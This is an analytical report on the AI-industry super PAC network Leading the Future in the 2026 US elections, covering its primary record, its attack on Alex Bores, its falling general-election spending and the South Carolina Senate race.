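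The network probably left AI out of ads supporting its candidates because the subject was unpopular. The Tribune noted that polls showed most voters were sceptical of AI and did not want data centers in their communities. The network did attack state AI laws in an early ad against Alex Bores in New York.

The practice was common. Duong found that most ads from the cryptocurrency industry were not about cryptocurrency. Public First's committees also praised or criticised Trump depending on the audience. Still, the practice limits what the wins can show about public opinion. For example, Oregon Democrats who liked what they heard about Hoyle and drug companies were not voting for federal preemption.

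### How impressive was the record?

The network treated the wins as proof that its approach worked. After the March primaries its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said it was "proud to back three successful candidates" who would be "champions for innovation in Congress". In April Zac Moffatt said that success in the primaries had let the network expand into more races, and in May he spoke of building a "deep bench of pro-innovation leaders".

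The win rate falls when the easier races are excluded. The shares by dollar below use the amounts the super PACs reported to the FEC for each candidate.

| Candidates the network supported | Won | Share of candidates | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 27 | 26 | 96% | 91% |
| Without incumbents | 18 of 19 | 95% | 88% |
| Without incumbents or clear favourites | 5 of 6 | 83% | 76% |

A candidate counts as a clear favourite here if they had Trump's endorsement, had led a first round before the network spent anything, or, in Fuller's case, were the Republican in a special election for a safe seat. Excluding the clear favourites leaves only Bean, Buckhout, Gober, Jackson, Kingston and McAdams. Six races are too few for a reliable win rate, and one more defeat would have cut the rate to 67 percent. Not all six were long shots, since Bean, Jackson and McAdams had served in Congress.

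These figures leave out the $8.2 million the network spent against Bores, who lost. Counting it as money on the winning side would raise the share of money in the first row to 94 percent. The figures also leave out eight candidates whose primaries were held from late July onwards, who account for $3.3 million of the network's spending. Those races probably added few defeats. White found that the cryptocurrency and AI industries together got the results they wanted in the primaries for 80 of 88 seats, failed in four and had mixed results in four. But only 72 percent of their money was on the winning side, because they tended to spend more on the races they lost.

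The main objection to the network's claims is that most of these candidates would have won anyway. Adam Kovacevich, who heads the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, made a version of this argument in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026), saying that AI super PACs mostly support incumbents, who nearly always win. His point applies less to this network, because only eight of its 27 candidates were incumbents, and they received about a quarter of the money.

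Trump's endorsement explains more of the record. He endorsed at least ten of the network's non-incumbent Republicans, and all ten won. Conroy and Yang (2026), in *Trump's endorsees won 96% of their primaries in 2026*, found that 61 of the 69 non-incumbents (88 percent) he endorsed in contested primaries won. At that rate, about nine of the network's ten would have won, so its money can't have added many wins, though it might have mattered in one or two races.

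The Public First network had a similar record. By early July it had backed candidates in 11 races, and its only loss was Bores. The two networks have opposing aims, but both won nearly all their races because they rarely opposed each other and often picked candidates who were already ahead.

The network's money is most likely to have changed the result in some of the races with no incumbent, although the wins alone don't prove that it did. The network spent nearly $1 million on Kingston before Trump had taken a side, and it paid for about half of the advertising for Gober. Bean and McAdams each had more than $1 million of support.

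Backing a likely winner can still be worth the money. Ian Vandewalker of the Brennan Center for Justice, a research and advocacy institute, told the Tribune that candidates usually notice who spends money to support them. A long list of wins also strengthens the warning to other politicians that the Fairshake method depends on. Before the vote in Bores's district, White predicted in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* that whichever side won would use its victory as "sort of a threat towards other candidates".

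## What happened when it tried to stop Alex Bores in New York?

Alex Bores lost the Democratic primary in New York's 12th District on 23 June 2026 by 4,303 votes, after the network spent $8.2 million on ads against him, 22 percent of its 2026 spending on candidates for Congress. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the AI law that made Bores a target, and groups that favour regulation spent about twice as much to help Bores as the network spent to stop him.

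### Why the network chose Bores

The 12th District covers Manhattan from 14th Street to the top of Central Park and has the highest income per person of any district in the country. It is safely Democratic. When Jerry Nadler, who had served in the House since 1992, announced his retirement in September 2025, many Democrats entered the race. Bores joined in October. He had represented part of the Upper East Side in the State Assembly since 2023, and before that worked in technology for nearly a decade, including about five years at the data company Palantir.

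Bores co-wrote the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law, which the legislature passed in June 2025. The network named him as its first target on 17 November, before Governor Kathy Hochul had signed the act. She weakened it significantly before signing it in December. The network's leaders accused Bores of pushing "ideological and politically motivated legislation" that would "handcuff" the country's lead in AI, according to Newsio's *AI industry-backed super PAC targets New York Democrat in opening shot* (2025).

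The network supported regulating AI but wanted Congress to take the lead, as Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi (2026) reported in *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*. Bores was running for Congress and promised to regulate AI there, so that preference alone doesn't explain why the network opposed him. They disagreed about how strict a federal law should be and whether states could go further.

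It also doesn't explain why the network didn't target Lasher. Adam Kovacevich of the trade group Chamber of Progress told Rogelberg the network wanted to warn other politicians that it would target anyone who led a push for AI regulation without the industry's input. Bores had led the push in New York, while Lasher was one of the bill's co-sponsors.

Bores may also have looked easy to beat. He was polling in single digits before the network got involved, according to Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI safety laws. A group that wants to make an example of someone has a reason to pick a candidate who is already likely to lose, because other politicians will see the attack followed by the defeat. There is no direct evidence that the network reasoned this way.

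### The attack ads

The network bought its first ads in New York and Texas in late 2025 and told CNN they were the "opening phase" of its midterm campaign. Think Big ran the New York ads. An early one argued that AI laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation", according to WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026).

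By January 2026 Think Big's attack ads had moved on to immigration. City & State (2026) reported that the group had spent nearly $120,000 on its first attack ad in December and then $326,000 on one about Bores's work at Palantir, which supplies software to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). The second ad claimed that Bores had made hundreds of thousands of dollars from "building and selling the tech for ICE", an accusation that could be very damaging in a Manhattan Democratic primary during Trump's second term.

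Bores's campaign sent Think Big a cease-and-desist letter that called the ad's claims "false and defamatory", but Think Big did not back down. Bores maintained that he had left Palantir in 2019 because of the ICE contract. Bloomberg News later reported conflicting accounts of his departure, which he disputed.

He also accused the network's backers of hypocrisy. "I quit their company over its ICE contract," he said in a statement quoted by KEYT, adding that they had profited from it. This was a fair point about Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded Palantir, but Lonsdale's company was a minor donor, and its reported gift went to the network's Republican committee, not to Think Big.

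By June, Think Big was attacking Bores over money. Fortune (2026) described a commercial break, during a televised debate, in which three of the five ads were about him. In its ad, Think Big claimed that Bores was "bought and sold" by corporate interests. The next ad supported him. In it, a robotic voice playing the super PAC said that Trump's biggest donors had paid for it to "destroy Alex Bores". The third presented him as a champion of the working class.

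### How Bores used the attacks

Bores treated the attacks as a reason to vote for him. Common Dreams reported that when the network first named him as a target, he said its donors were "telling on themselves" if they feared being regulated by people who understood their business. A week before the primary, he called the network's spending "a credential" in *Alex Bores* (2026), an article he wrote for The Nation. He also wrote that the network had promised to spend at least $10 million against him and that its founders had said they wanted to "make an example" of him.

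The attention probably helped him raise money, although no published figure separates donations prompted by the attacks from the rest. By 3 June his campaign had raised $3.65 million, about $1 million more than Lasher's. As of February, most of his contributions had come from outside New York City and only 12 percent from within the district, so many of his donors could not vote for him.

The attacks also drew in much larger sums from outside groups. Public First's Democratic committee made its first purchase, of $450,000, in February, when the network had already spent $1.1 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who had invested in Anthropic, set up a super PAC called You Can Push Back. Progressive groups and unions funded another, the Guardrails Alliance. Its first ads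 cost $250,000 and, according to Wimbish in The American Prospect, highlighted how much AI billionaires wanted Bores to lose.

Bores's opponents Lasher and Jack Schlossberg, a social media personality and grandson of John F. Kennedy, attacked him over this help, arguing that he would owe favours to the cryptocurrency industry. Bores had been campaigning against rich technology donors, which became harder once other rich technology donors were paying for most of his advertising.

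### How much each side spent

Published figures for the spending against Bores range from $7.6 million, counted in the week before the vote, to the final $8.2 million. On election night Bores put it at more than $10 million, which matches what the network had promised to spend but exceeds what it reported to the FEC. Those reports would not include issue ads by its nonprofit, Build American AI, but there is no evidence that such ads account for the difference.

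Estimates of the money spent for Bores vary more, mainly because they include different groups:

- **About $11 million.** West Side Spirit's *Micah Lasher Clinches NY-12 Democratic Nomination in Crowded Race* gives this figure for Public First alone. It may come from filings made before the last days of the campaign.
- **About $13 million.** This is the figure for Public First in NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. Sledge counted $21.3 million from the two AI networks together, which also leaves $13.1 million for Public First after subtracting the $8.2 million.
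- **About $15 million.** WYSU reported more than $23 million for and against Bores from groups linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. Subtracting the network's share leaves about $15 million, so this count probably includes some smaller committees.
- **About $18 million.** City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* (2026) took this figure from Politico. It includes Larsen's super PAC, which spent $3.3 million and accounts for the gap between $15 million and $18 million.
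- **$19 million.** Rogelberg gives this total for all the super PACs that backed Bores because they favour AI safety rules.

A separate super PAC, Stand For New York, spent $10 million to help Lasher. Its only donor was Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor and Lasher's former boss. Gothamist put all outside spending in the race at more than $39 million. The only House primary that has ever cost more was the 2026 contest in Kentucky's 4th District, according to data from the ad-tracking firm AdImpact cited in the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler*.

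The two leading candidates therefore benefited from nearly equal outside spending, with about $18 million supporting Bores and about $18 million going to ads that promoted Lasher or attacked Bores.

### The result

| Candidate | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Micah Lasher | 41,940 | 38.9% |
| Alex Bores | 37,637 | 34.9% |
| Jack Schlossberg | 11,719 | 10.9% |
| Nina Schwalbe | 7,819 | 7.2% |
| George Conway | 6,588 | 6.1% |
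| Others and write-ins | 2,187 | 2.0% |

In his victory speech, Lasher addressed "the two big AI companies" that had taken an interest in the seat. On protecting children, jobs and the environment, he said, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you." He won the general election in November.

### Did the network win?

The network set out to stop Bores, and he lost. NOTUS called the result one of the network's first victories in a competitive election. Bores himself had written a week before the vote that if attack ads could keep him out of Congress, the "chilling effect" would reach every statehouse and congressional office. But after he lost, he said that "the example set here was not the one the AI oligarchs intended".

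The network did not publicly claim credit for Bores's defeat. When Axios asked about it for *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, the network's co-leader Josh Vlasto said only that it would keep backing candidates who supported a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails". Calvin took this as a sign that "they know they were not responsible for it". That is a lot to infer from a short statement, and the network may have held back to avoid angering Democrats it still wanted as allies.

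Bores's loss was a weaker warning to other politicians considering AI bills than it seems. He faced $8.2 million in attack ads, but he also received about $18 million in support and came within four points of winning. On the same day in Utah, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator whom the White House had pressed to drop an AI transparency bill, won his race for the state senate after campaigning against AI super PAC money.

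### Did it lose because Lasher agreed with Bores?

The network gained little on policy. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centers. When The New Yorker asked Bores to name a policy on which he and Lasher disagreed, he couldn't. Kovacevich concluded that the network had failed to keep a supporter of AI regulation out of the seat. He thought Public First had failed too, because it had wanted to say that it elected "a vocal AI regulation champion".

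The two men would probably have voted alike on AI in Congress, but they might not have put the same effort into the issue. Bores had written an AI law and made the subject central to his campaign, while Lasher ran on his record in Democratic politics and on issues such as housing and affordability. If the network mainly feared that Bores would write federal AI bills and push hard for them, it got some of what it wanted. But Molly White told NPR that one "fairly junior congressperson" was unlikely to have much influence on AI legislation in the next couple of years.

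A bolder version of the argument is that the network's attacks turned Bores into a serious candidate. Calvin claimed that a backlash against them had lifted Bores to "within a few thousand votes" of winning. Piper (2026) made a similar case in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC*, published the day before the vote. Like Brad Carson of Public First, she argued that Fairshake's method did not suit an issue voters cared about.

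The polls support only part of this. All but the Emerson poll came from Democratic firms.

| Poll dates, 2026 | Pollster | Bores | Lasher | Schlossberg | Conway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–9 February | Schoen Cooperman | 9% | 8% | 23% | 16% |
| 22–25 February | Schoen Cooperman | 11% | 6% | 23% | 13% |
| 25 February–2 March | GQR | 11% | 11% | 25% | 16% |
| 26–27 February | Public Policy Polling | 20% | 19% | 18% | 13% |
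| 9–13 March | Hart Research | 19% | 14% | 22% | 10% |
| 16–22 April | Honan Strategy | 19% | 28% | 20% | 9% |
| 6–9 May | Hart Research | 21% | 20% | 17% | 10% |
| 11–15 May | Tavern Research | 20% | 16% | 17% | 9% |
| 12–14 May | GQR | 26% | 23% | 14% | 17% |
| 16–17 May | Emerson College | 20% | 22% | 11% | 10% |

Bores gained support, but he was still at 9 percent in early February, after more than two months of publicity as the network's main target. He did much better in most polls after the groups supporting him began to spend. The attack may have helped him mainly by bringing in that money, and less by winning voters' sympathy.

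Lasher's support grew almost as fast, although the network had neither attacked nor helped him. GQR polled the race in late February and again in mid-May. Between the two polls, Bores gained 15 points, Lasher gained 12, and Schlossberg lost 11. Voters in a crowded race seem to have settled on two candidates, and Bores might have become one of them without the network's attention.

Piper's claim about how much voters care also needs qualifying. Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, surveyed more than 6,000 people and found that AI had risen in importance faster than any other issue but still ranked 29th out of 39.

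### Did either side's money decide the race?

Lasher had strong advantages unrelated to AI. He had worked for Nadler, and Nadler, Hochul, Bloomberg and many of the district's influential Democratic clubs endorsed him (Nichols, 2026, *How a New York Primary Wound Up at the Center*). He also represented the Upper West Side, which had been Nadler's base. In 2022, redistricting forced Nadler to run against Carolyn Maloney, who represented the Upper East Side, and Nadler won. Maloney and several large unions endorsed Bores in 2026.

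The voting mostly followed this pattern. Lasher easily won the Upper West Side, and Bores did best in younger areas such as Kips Bay and Hudson Yards. But Lasher also won many Upper East Side precincts that observers had expected Bores to carry. The attack ads may have hurt Bores in his own neighbourhood, or Lasher's endorsements may have appealed to the older, regular primary voters there, but the precinct results can't distinguish between these explanations.

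The polls showed no clear favourite, although Rogelberg wrote that Lasher had been expected to win. Bores was narrowly ahead of Lasher in three of the four May polls. In the fourth, by Emerson, Lasher led by two points with 32 percent of voters undecided. He won the election by four points, so the gap barely changed during the final five weeks, despite heavy advertising on both sides.

Both sides' spending could have moved votes and still produced that stability, if the effects roughly cancelled out. Bores would have won if 2,152 people, or 2 percent of those who voted, had switched to him from Lasher. Either the network's $8.2 million or Bloomberg's $10 million could have moved that many votes.

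The network's decision to attack Bores still probably did him more good than harm. Public First might have supported him anyway because he wrote the RAISE Act, but Larsen's super PAC and the Guardrails Alliance both said they were spending in response to the network. If the network had stayed out, Bores would have avoided $8.2 million in attack ads, but he would also have lost much of the $18 million spent to help him and the cause that made him nationally known. He would then have been one of several little-known candidates running against Lasher, who had Nadler's endorsement and Bloomberg's money.

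## Why did its spending fall after the primaries?

The network spent about $10 million on the general election, little more than a third of what it had spent on primaries. It could have spent more, since it finished with at least $20 million left. It did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment, so the available explanations come from donors, rivals and outside observers. The two best-supported explanations are that AI had become so unpopular that help from an AI super PAC could hurt a candidate, and that the network mostly backed people in safe seats, who needed little help after winning their primaries.

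### How large was the fall?

Stan reported WIRED's estimate of about $10 million for the general election. Subtracting that from Citation Needed's total of $37.6 million leaves about $27.6 million for the primaries. This is consistent with an earlier count by OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks political money, which put the network's spending at $23.5 million by late June, according to WYSU. The later primaries added roughly $4 million.

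| What is counted | Primaries | General election | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All spending on candidates | $27.6 million | About $10 million | 64% |
| Without the ads against Alex Bores | $19.4 million | About $10 million | 48% |

The Bores race accounts for almost half of the difference. Without it, the network still spent nearly twice as much on primaries as on the general election.

The primaries also lasted much longer. The network's spending rose from about $3 million a month on the primaries, between December 2025 and August 2026, to about $5 million a month in the two months before the general election. But campaigns normally buy most of their general election advertising in those two months, so a network trying to influence the result would have increased its spending by much more.

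Observers had expected more spending after the primaries. In April Axios reported that AI super PACs were laying the groundwork for competitive races, and in July, citing the latest filings, it said "the biggest spending may lie ahead". Leading the Future then had $31.5 million in its own account. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said its resources would allow it to "continue building a deep bench of pro-innovation champions". He was promising more support for friendly candidates, but not necessarily in close races.

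Leading the Future put money into one competitive general election race. The cryptocurrency industry, whose method the network had copied, spent about $72 million of its $170 million on four such races, according to White's figures.

### Where the general election money went

That one race was for the Senate in South Carolina, where the network supported the Republican Darline Graham. The network had spent $7.4 million on the general election by 26 October, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of Sledge's analysis for The Intercept. About 31 percent of that, or $2.3 million, had gone to races that the election site FiftyPlusOne considered competitive, all of it for Graham.

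Citation Needed's later total for Graham is $5.2 million. The network therefore spent about $2.9 million of that after 26 October. Its total general election spending rose by roughly the same amount, so almost all the late money must have gone to South Carolina.

The remaining $5 million or so went to races where there was little doubt about who would win. WIRED described the general election money as mostly for safe seats. That was clearly true in late October, when safe seats had received 69 percent of it, but by election day their share had fallen to about half.

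Published figures identify only some of the safe-seat spending:

- Nathaniel Moran, a Republican congressman from Texas, received $200,000. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, noted that Moran had co-sponsored a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act, which made him an odd choice for a network opposed to strict regulation.
- Joseph Morelle, a New York Democrat, probably received at least $400,000. That is the gap between the network's support for him in the primary and its total for the year.
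- Julia Letlow, the Republican Senate candidate in Louisiana, probably received at least $300,000, by the same calculation.

Most of the general election money went to Republicans. The network spent $10.6 million supporting Democrats over the whole campaign, about $7.6 million of it in nine Democratic primaries. That left at most $3 million for Democrats in the general election, so at least about $7 million went to supporting Republicans.

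### What the 5 percent figure means

Sledge found that only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. That is a share of everything Leading the Future and Public First had spent on candidates, including in primaries, so it doesn't show how much of Leading the Future's general election spending went to contested races. The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026) gives the two networks' totals as $50.7 million for primaries and $8.5 million for the general election, so 5 percent is about $3 million.

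The analysis also came out before the last days of the campaign. With the later money included, the share for Leading the Future alone is almost three times as high.

| Whose spending | Date | Contested general election races | All spending on candidates | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both AI networks | 26 October | About $3 million | $59.2 million | 5% |
| Leading the Future's network | 26 October | $2.3 million | About $35 million | 7% |
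| Leading the Future's network | Final | $5.2 million | $37.6 million | 14% |

Even 14 percent is low compared with the cryptocurrency industry's 42 percent in its four competitive races. The 14 percent also depends on a single candidate, and the network's share would have been zero if it had not spent in South Carolina.

"Direct" spending excludes gifts to other committees, so Public First's part in the general election was larger than its own ads suggest. In October, for example, it gave $3 million to a super PAC supporting Scott Wiener, a California Democrat and longtime advocate of AI safety laws, according to Hashim and Irwin.

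### The turn to data centers

While spending less on candidates, the network began promoting data centers. Curi (2026), in *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states*, reported the start of an advertising campaign on 31 August. Build American AI, the network's nonprofit, said it had $50 million for such campaigns, beginning in three battleground states, according to Moore (2026) in *AI Money Floods State Fights Over Data Centers*.

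The nonprofit's announced $50 million is five times what the super PACs spent on candidates in the general election. If the nonprofit spent even half of it before November, the network shifted more money than it cut. But outsiders can't check how much the nonprofit spent or when.

In mid-October, Building the Future, the network's new super PAC for candidates who favoured data centers, began running ads. It had reported no donations up to 30 September, but it had just spent $400,000 supporting Graham, so Hashim and Irwin inferred that it had raised money after that date. It went on to spend $2.5 million.

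Data centers were a strange subject to choose if the network only wanted to avoid public anger. In August, Weigel (2026) wrote in *The year tech started losing* that the backlash against them had turned candidates in both parties into AI sceptics. His example was William Lawrence, the Democratic nominee for a competitive House seat in Michigan, whose campaign against data centers had set the tone for others. The industry still had a commercial reason to respond, because a company can tolerate a state reporting law but can't train or run its models without data centers.

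### Had the donors walked away?

Leading the Future received no new donations between July and September. At the end of September, The New York Times reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was withdrawing his support. *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) reported that he and his wife had given half of the $50 million they had promised. According to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026), Brockman told OpenAI's staff that he had no plans to give the rest and called the matter "so much of a distraction". This explains why the second $25 million never appeared in the super PACs' records.

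*How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) uses internal Slack messages to describe how OpenAI staff pushed Brockman to withdraw. Less than two weeks later, another donor, Ron Conway, said he regretted giving to the network. He made the statement through Jay Carney, a former press secretary to President Obama who was working for him.

Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company most closely associated with the network, also criticised the industry's political spending. In early October, a month before the election, he told Politico that AI money in politics was clearly not working (InoSMI's Russian translation of the interview, *Полное отсутствие понимания*, 2026). Altman is not among the network's reported donors and had no known role in its decisions, so the remark doesn't explain them. He also had a reason to distance OpenAI from a committee that was causing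 trouble with OpenAI's own staff.

Anthony Rivera-Rodriguez, a spokesman for Public First, told The Intercept that Leading the Future was "going dark" and that its "biggest backers are walking away". Brockman and Conway did walk away, but there is no report that Andreessen or Horowitz did. The loss of donors can't fully explain the low spending, because the network did not use the money it already had. But losing them may have made the network more careful, since it could no longer count on replacing what it spent.

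### AI money as a liability

Many observers thought the network had pulled back because voters disliked AI. Dayen (2026) argued in *AI Has Become a Punching Bag* that the industry's richest figures were holding back because their money might do candidates more harm than good. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that campaigns for tighter limits on political money, told Sledge that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". The Intercept compared the AI networks with AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobby, which it thought had also changed tactics in response to a public backlash.

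These are outsiders' inferences, but polling suggests that AI money had become risky for candidates. Guardrails Alliance, the super PAC that had supported Bores, commissioned Data for Progress to survey more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio. About three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate they knew an AI super PAC had backed, according to Bot Mutiny's October summary.

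That result probably overstates the effect. An opponent of the network paid for the poll, and people who disapprove of a donor in a survey may still vote for their party's candidate. Blue Rose Research's survey had also found that most other issues mattered more to voters than AI. The result also assumes that voters "knew" about the support. The network's ads rarely mentioned AI, so the money could only hurt a candidate if someone told voters about it.

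By autumn, Democrats were running ads about holding technology companies to account. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 races for Congress and governor in which Democratic campaigns or their allies ran such ads. It had found only two ads from 2020 to 2024 that mentioned the big technology companies. One of the new ads attacked Laurie Buckhout, the Republican the network had backed in North Carolina's primary, over her support from AI super PACs.

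Tech Oversight campaigns against the large technology companies, and its count includes ads about tax breaks and Elon Musk as well as AI. It argues that the number of ads is evidence the messages work, because campaigns test them before paying to broadcast them. That is plausible, although campaigns also copy each other, and a message can do well in testing without changing many votes. Whether or not the attacks worked, they mattered to the network because a candidate in a close race now had to consider whether $500,000 of friendly advertising was worth giving the opponent a new line of attack.

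Candidates the network supported faced organised opposition. By mid-October Guardrails Alliance had spent $1.2 million against them, and a new committee called Tomorrow Together had announced $4 million in spending, according to Hashim and Irwin.

In November, voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures, Stan reported. The network could not have known this when it planned its autumn spending, but the result suggests that the hostility observers described was real and extended well beyond people who answer polls about AI.

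The South Carolina race is the main evidence against the explanation that the network spent less for fear of hurting its own candidates. It chose a close contest there and spent more as election day approached, although Graham's opponent was calling her "Data Center Darline". Perhaps Graham's position on data centers was already so well known by then that the network's support could do little further damage.

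### Did the Bores race scare it off?

Sledge suggested that the Bores primary had "forced the industry to step away from the limelight". Bores told him that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". Guardrails Alliance and Chris Larsen's super PAC had both entered politics in response to the network's attacks, so the network's leaders had good reason not to repeat them.

The spending records partly support this. The network never reported another dollar spent against a candidate for Congress.

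The network kept supporting candidates after the New York primary, spending more than $600,000 each on Jay Feely, Amanda McKinney and Dan Koh. The Bores race may explain why the attacks ended, but it doesn't explain why the network spent so little in November.

### Safe seats and the end of the primaries

A simpler explanation is that the network had already done most of what it wanted. It mainly supported candidates in seats that one party was almost certain to hold. Once Chris Gober had won the Republican nomination in his Texas district, for example, spending another $700,000 would have made very little difference.

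The later spending on safe seats makes sense as a reward. White calls this a "back the winners" strategy when cryptocurrency committees use it. Those committees give small sums to candidates who will win anyway, which rewards loyalty and improves the committees' win rate. Sledge told The Intercept's podcast that the AI networks might simply want "a few friends in Congress", because a few members can sometimes stop a bill.

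This explanation doesn't assume that the network changed its plan, and it fits where the network spent its money from March onwards. It fits the expectations of April and July less well, and it doesn't explain why the network did not follow the cryptocurrency industry into competitive races, where a few million dollars might have decided who won. The most obvious difference between the two industries is that AI is unpopular, but the cryptocurrency committees also had far more money to spend.

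Public First's spending is only weak evidence for this explanation, because the group may have been short of money it could use, unlike Leading the Future. Public First spent about $23 million on primaries and only $1.1 million on the general election by 26 October, even though its position on regulation was popular. But its three super PACs had only about $2.1 million between them at the end of June, according to Axios, and Anthropic had barred Public First's nonprofit from spending the company's gift on elections.

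### A likely Democratic majority

By September, Republicans were in danger of losing one or both chambers of Congress. Legum and Crosby (2026) reported in *Corporate mercenary is a bipartisan profession* that AI companies and executives had given $42 million to MAGA Inc., President Trump's super PAC, and that the industry had now turned to Carney to rebuild its ties with Democrats. If the industry expected to need Democratic votes in Congress, it had a reason not to campaign against Democrats in the autumn.

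This may help to explain why the network stayed out of close House races, but no one involved has given it as the reason. The spending in South Carolina is again evidence against it, because a network trying to please the next Democratic majority would have divided its money differently. About half of the general election money went to keeping the Senate seat there in Republican hands, and Republicans received at least twice as much as Democrats overall.

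### Was it saving the money?

The network may also have wanted to keep money in reserve between campaigns, as Fairshake did after 2024. In October Hashim predicted that Leading the Future would avoid big moves before the midterms and then regroup with a "much more partisan" plan for 2028.

The unspent $20 million is consistent with that plan, but the network would also have that money left if it had found no good use for it. No one from the network has been quoted as saying it was saving for 2028. But it had more reason to save than it did in July, because it had received no new gifts in the summer and Brockman's second payment had been cancelled.

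## How did its candidates do in November?

The network spent the most in the general election, roughly $5 million, on Darline Graham, who lost South Carolina's Senate race. Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina, two House candidates it had supported in primaries, also lost. Jay Feely's race in Arizona was still too close to call the next morning. The network did far better in safe seats, where most of its candidates were running. Its win rate could therefore be about 90 percent or zero, depending on which races are included.

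### The South Carolina Senate race

Senator Lindsey Graham won the Republican primary in June and expected to win a fifth term in November. American Mission, the network's committee for Republican contests, spent $374,286 supporting him. He died of a ruptured aorta on 11 July, leaving the seat open.

Governor Henry McMaster appointed Graham's sister Darline to serve until the term ended in January, and President Trump publicly urged her to run for the next one. She had led the state's Commission for the Blind but had never run for office. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that some Republicans objected to giving her a six-year term because of her family ties. Chad Walldorf, a Republican donor, said he respected her work for people with disabilities but voters were being asked to make a "leap".

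Ten candidates entered a special primary in August. Graham and Ralph Norman, a hardline conservative congressman, advanced to a runoff on 25 August, and Graham won. In her victory speech, which PBS covered, she told Trump that the win "would not have been possible without you".

Outside groups had given Graham a large advantage. States Newsroom's *Here’s what happened to the late Sen. Graham’s leftover campaign dollars* (2026) reported these totals for the two rounds:

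| Candidate | Outside money in support | Outside money in opposition |
|---|---|---|
| Darline Graham | At least $5 million | $392,000 |
| Ralph Norman | $517,000 | At least $4.9 million |

Two super PACs that had long worked for Darline Graham's brother supplied $8.2 million of the money on her side. The pro-Trump super PAC MAGA Inc. added $827,000 on the last day of the runoff, according to AP's *MAGA Inc. spends $827,000 to back Darline Graham*. A clean energy group also announced $1 million in spending against Norman, who had opposed tax credits for the industry.

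By early October, American Mission had spent $1,194,965 on Darline Graham in the runoff and general election combined, according to Citation Needed. Even if all of that went into the runoff, it was only about 12 percent of the outside money that helped her win the nomination.

The network's total spending for Graham quadrupled between early October and election day, and Building the Future, its pro-data-center committee, joined American Mission in supporting her. Sataua (2026) reported in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* that her Democratic opponent, the doctor Annie Andrews, used the network's support against her and called her "Data Center Darline".

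Andrews had raised $10.8 million by the end of June, before anyone knew the seat would be open. Graham also had trouble in her own party. Six days after the runoff, reporters asked Norman what he would tell an undecided voter, and he replied, "Vote for Ralph Norman." His office said he had misheard the question and was not running as a write-in candidate.

Democrat Annie Andrews beat Darline Graham in South Carolina's Senate race, 51.1 percent to 46.7 percent. The Associated Press had projected her victory by late evening on election night (Broderick, *Democrat Annie Andrews notches upset win in South Carolina Senate race*, 2026). Trump had carried the state by 17.9 points in 2024, and Lindsey Graham had won his Senate race there by 10.3 points in 2020 (Silverman and Frank, *Annie Andrews Beats Darline Graham, Delivering South Carolina Shock*). The margin shifted toward the Democrats by about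 22 points from the 2024 presidential race and 15 points from the 2020 Senate race. *Democrat Annie Andrews wins US Senate election in South Carolina* (The Sumter Item, 2026) described the win as the end of decades of Republican dominance.

### Why there are three totals for Graham

News reports and trackers give the network's spending on Graham as $4.1 million, $4.8 million or $5.2 million. All three figures trace back to Molly White's work.

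| Figure | Where it appeared | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly $4.1 million | White's article, early on 4 November | AI money for Graham in the runoff and general election |
| $4,801,981 | Sataua's article, later that morning | American Mission and Building the Future |
| $5.2 million | Citation Needed's tracker, December | The same two committees, possibly with money for Lindsey Graham |

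The lowest figure comes from *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026), and Sataua took the middle one from White's tracker less than three hours later. White probably wrote the article before the tracker included the last reports. The network was spending heavily in the final days, so a total could be out of date within a day or two.

Late reports could also explain the rise to $5.2 million, or the tracker may have combined spending on Darline Graham and Lindsey Graham because they ran for the same seat. Adding the $374,286 that American Mission spent on Lindsey Graham to the $4,801,981 gives $5,176,267, which rounds to $5.2 million. If the tracker did combine them, $4.8 million is the better figure for Darline Graham alone.

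Some of that money went into the August runoff. American Mission had spent at most $1.2 million on her by early October, so the network spent between $3.6 million and $4.8 million on her general election campaign, or slightly more if late reports account for the highest total.

Citation Needed published a fourth figure, $2,291,378, during the campaign. It combines American Mission's spending with that of Fellowship PAC, a cryptocurrency committee, so it doesn't measure what the network alone spent.

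### The other competitive races

A competitive race is one that forecasters rate as a toss-up or only leaning to one side. White's article of 4 November covers 16 such races in which crypto or AI super PACs had an interest. The network had spent money on candidates in four of them. Sataua included Florida's 25th District among the most competitive races, but it is not one of White's 16.

| Race | Network's candidate | Sum | When the network spent it | Result, as counted on 4 November |
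|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Darline Graham (R) | $4.8 million to $5.2 million | Runoff and general election, mostly after early October | Lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
| Arizona 1st | Jay Feely (R) | $616,000 | Primary | Too close to call |
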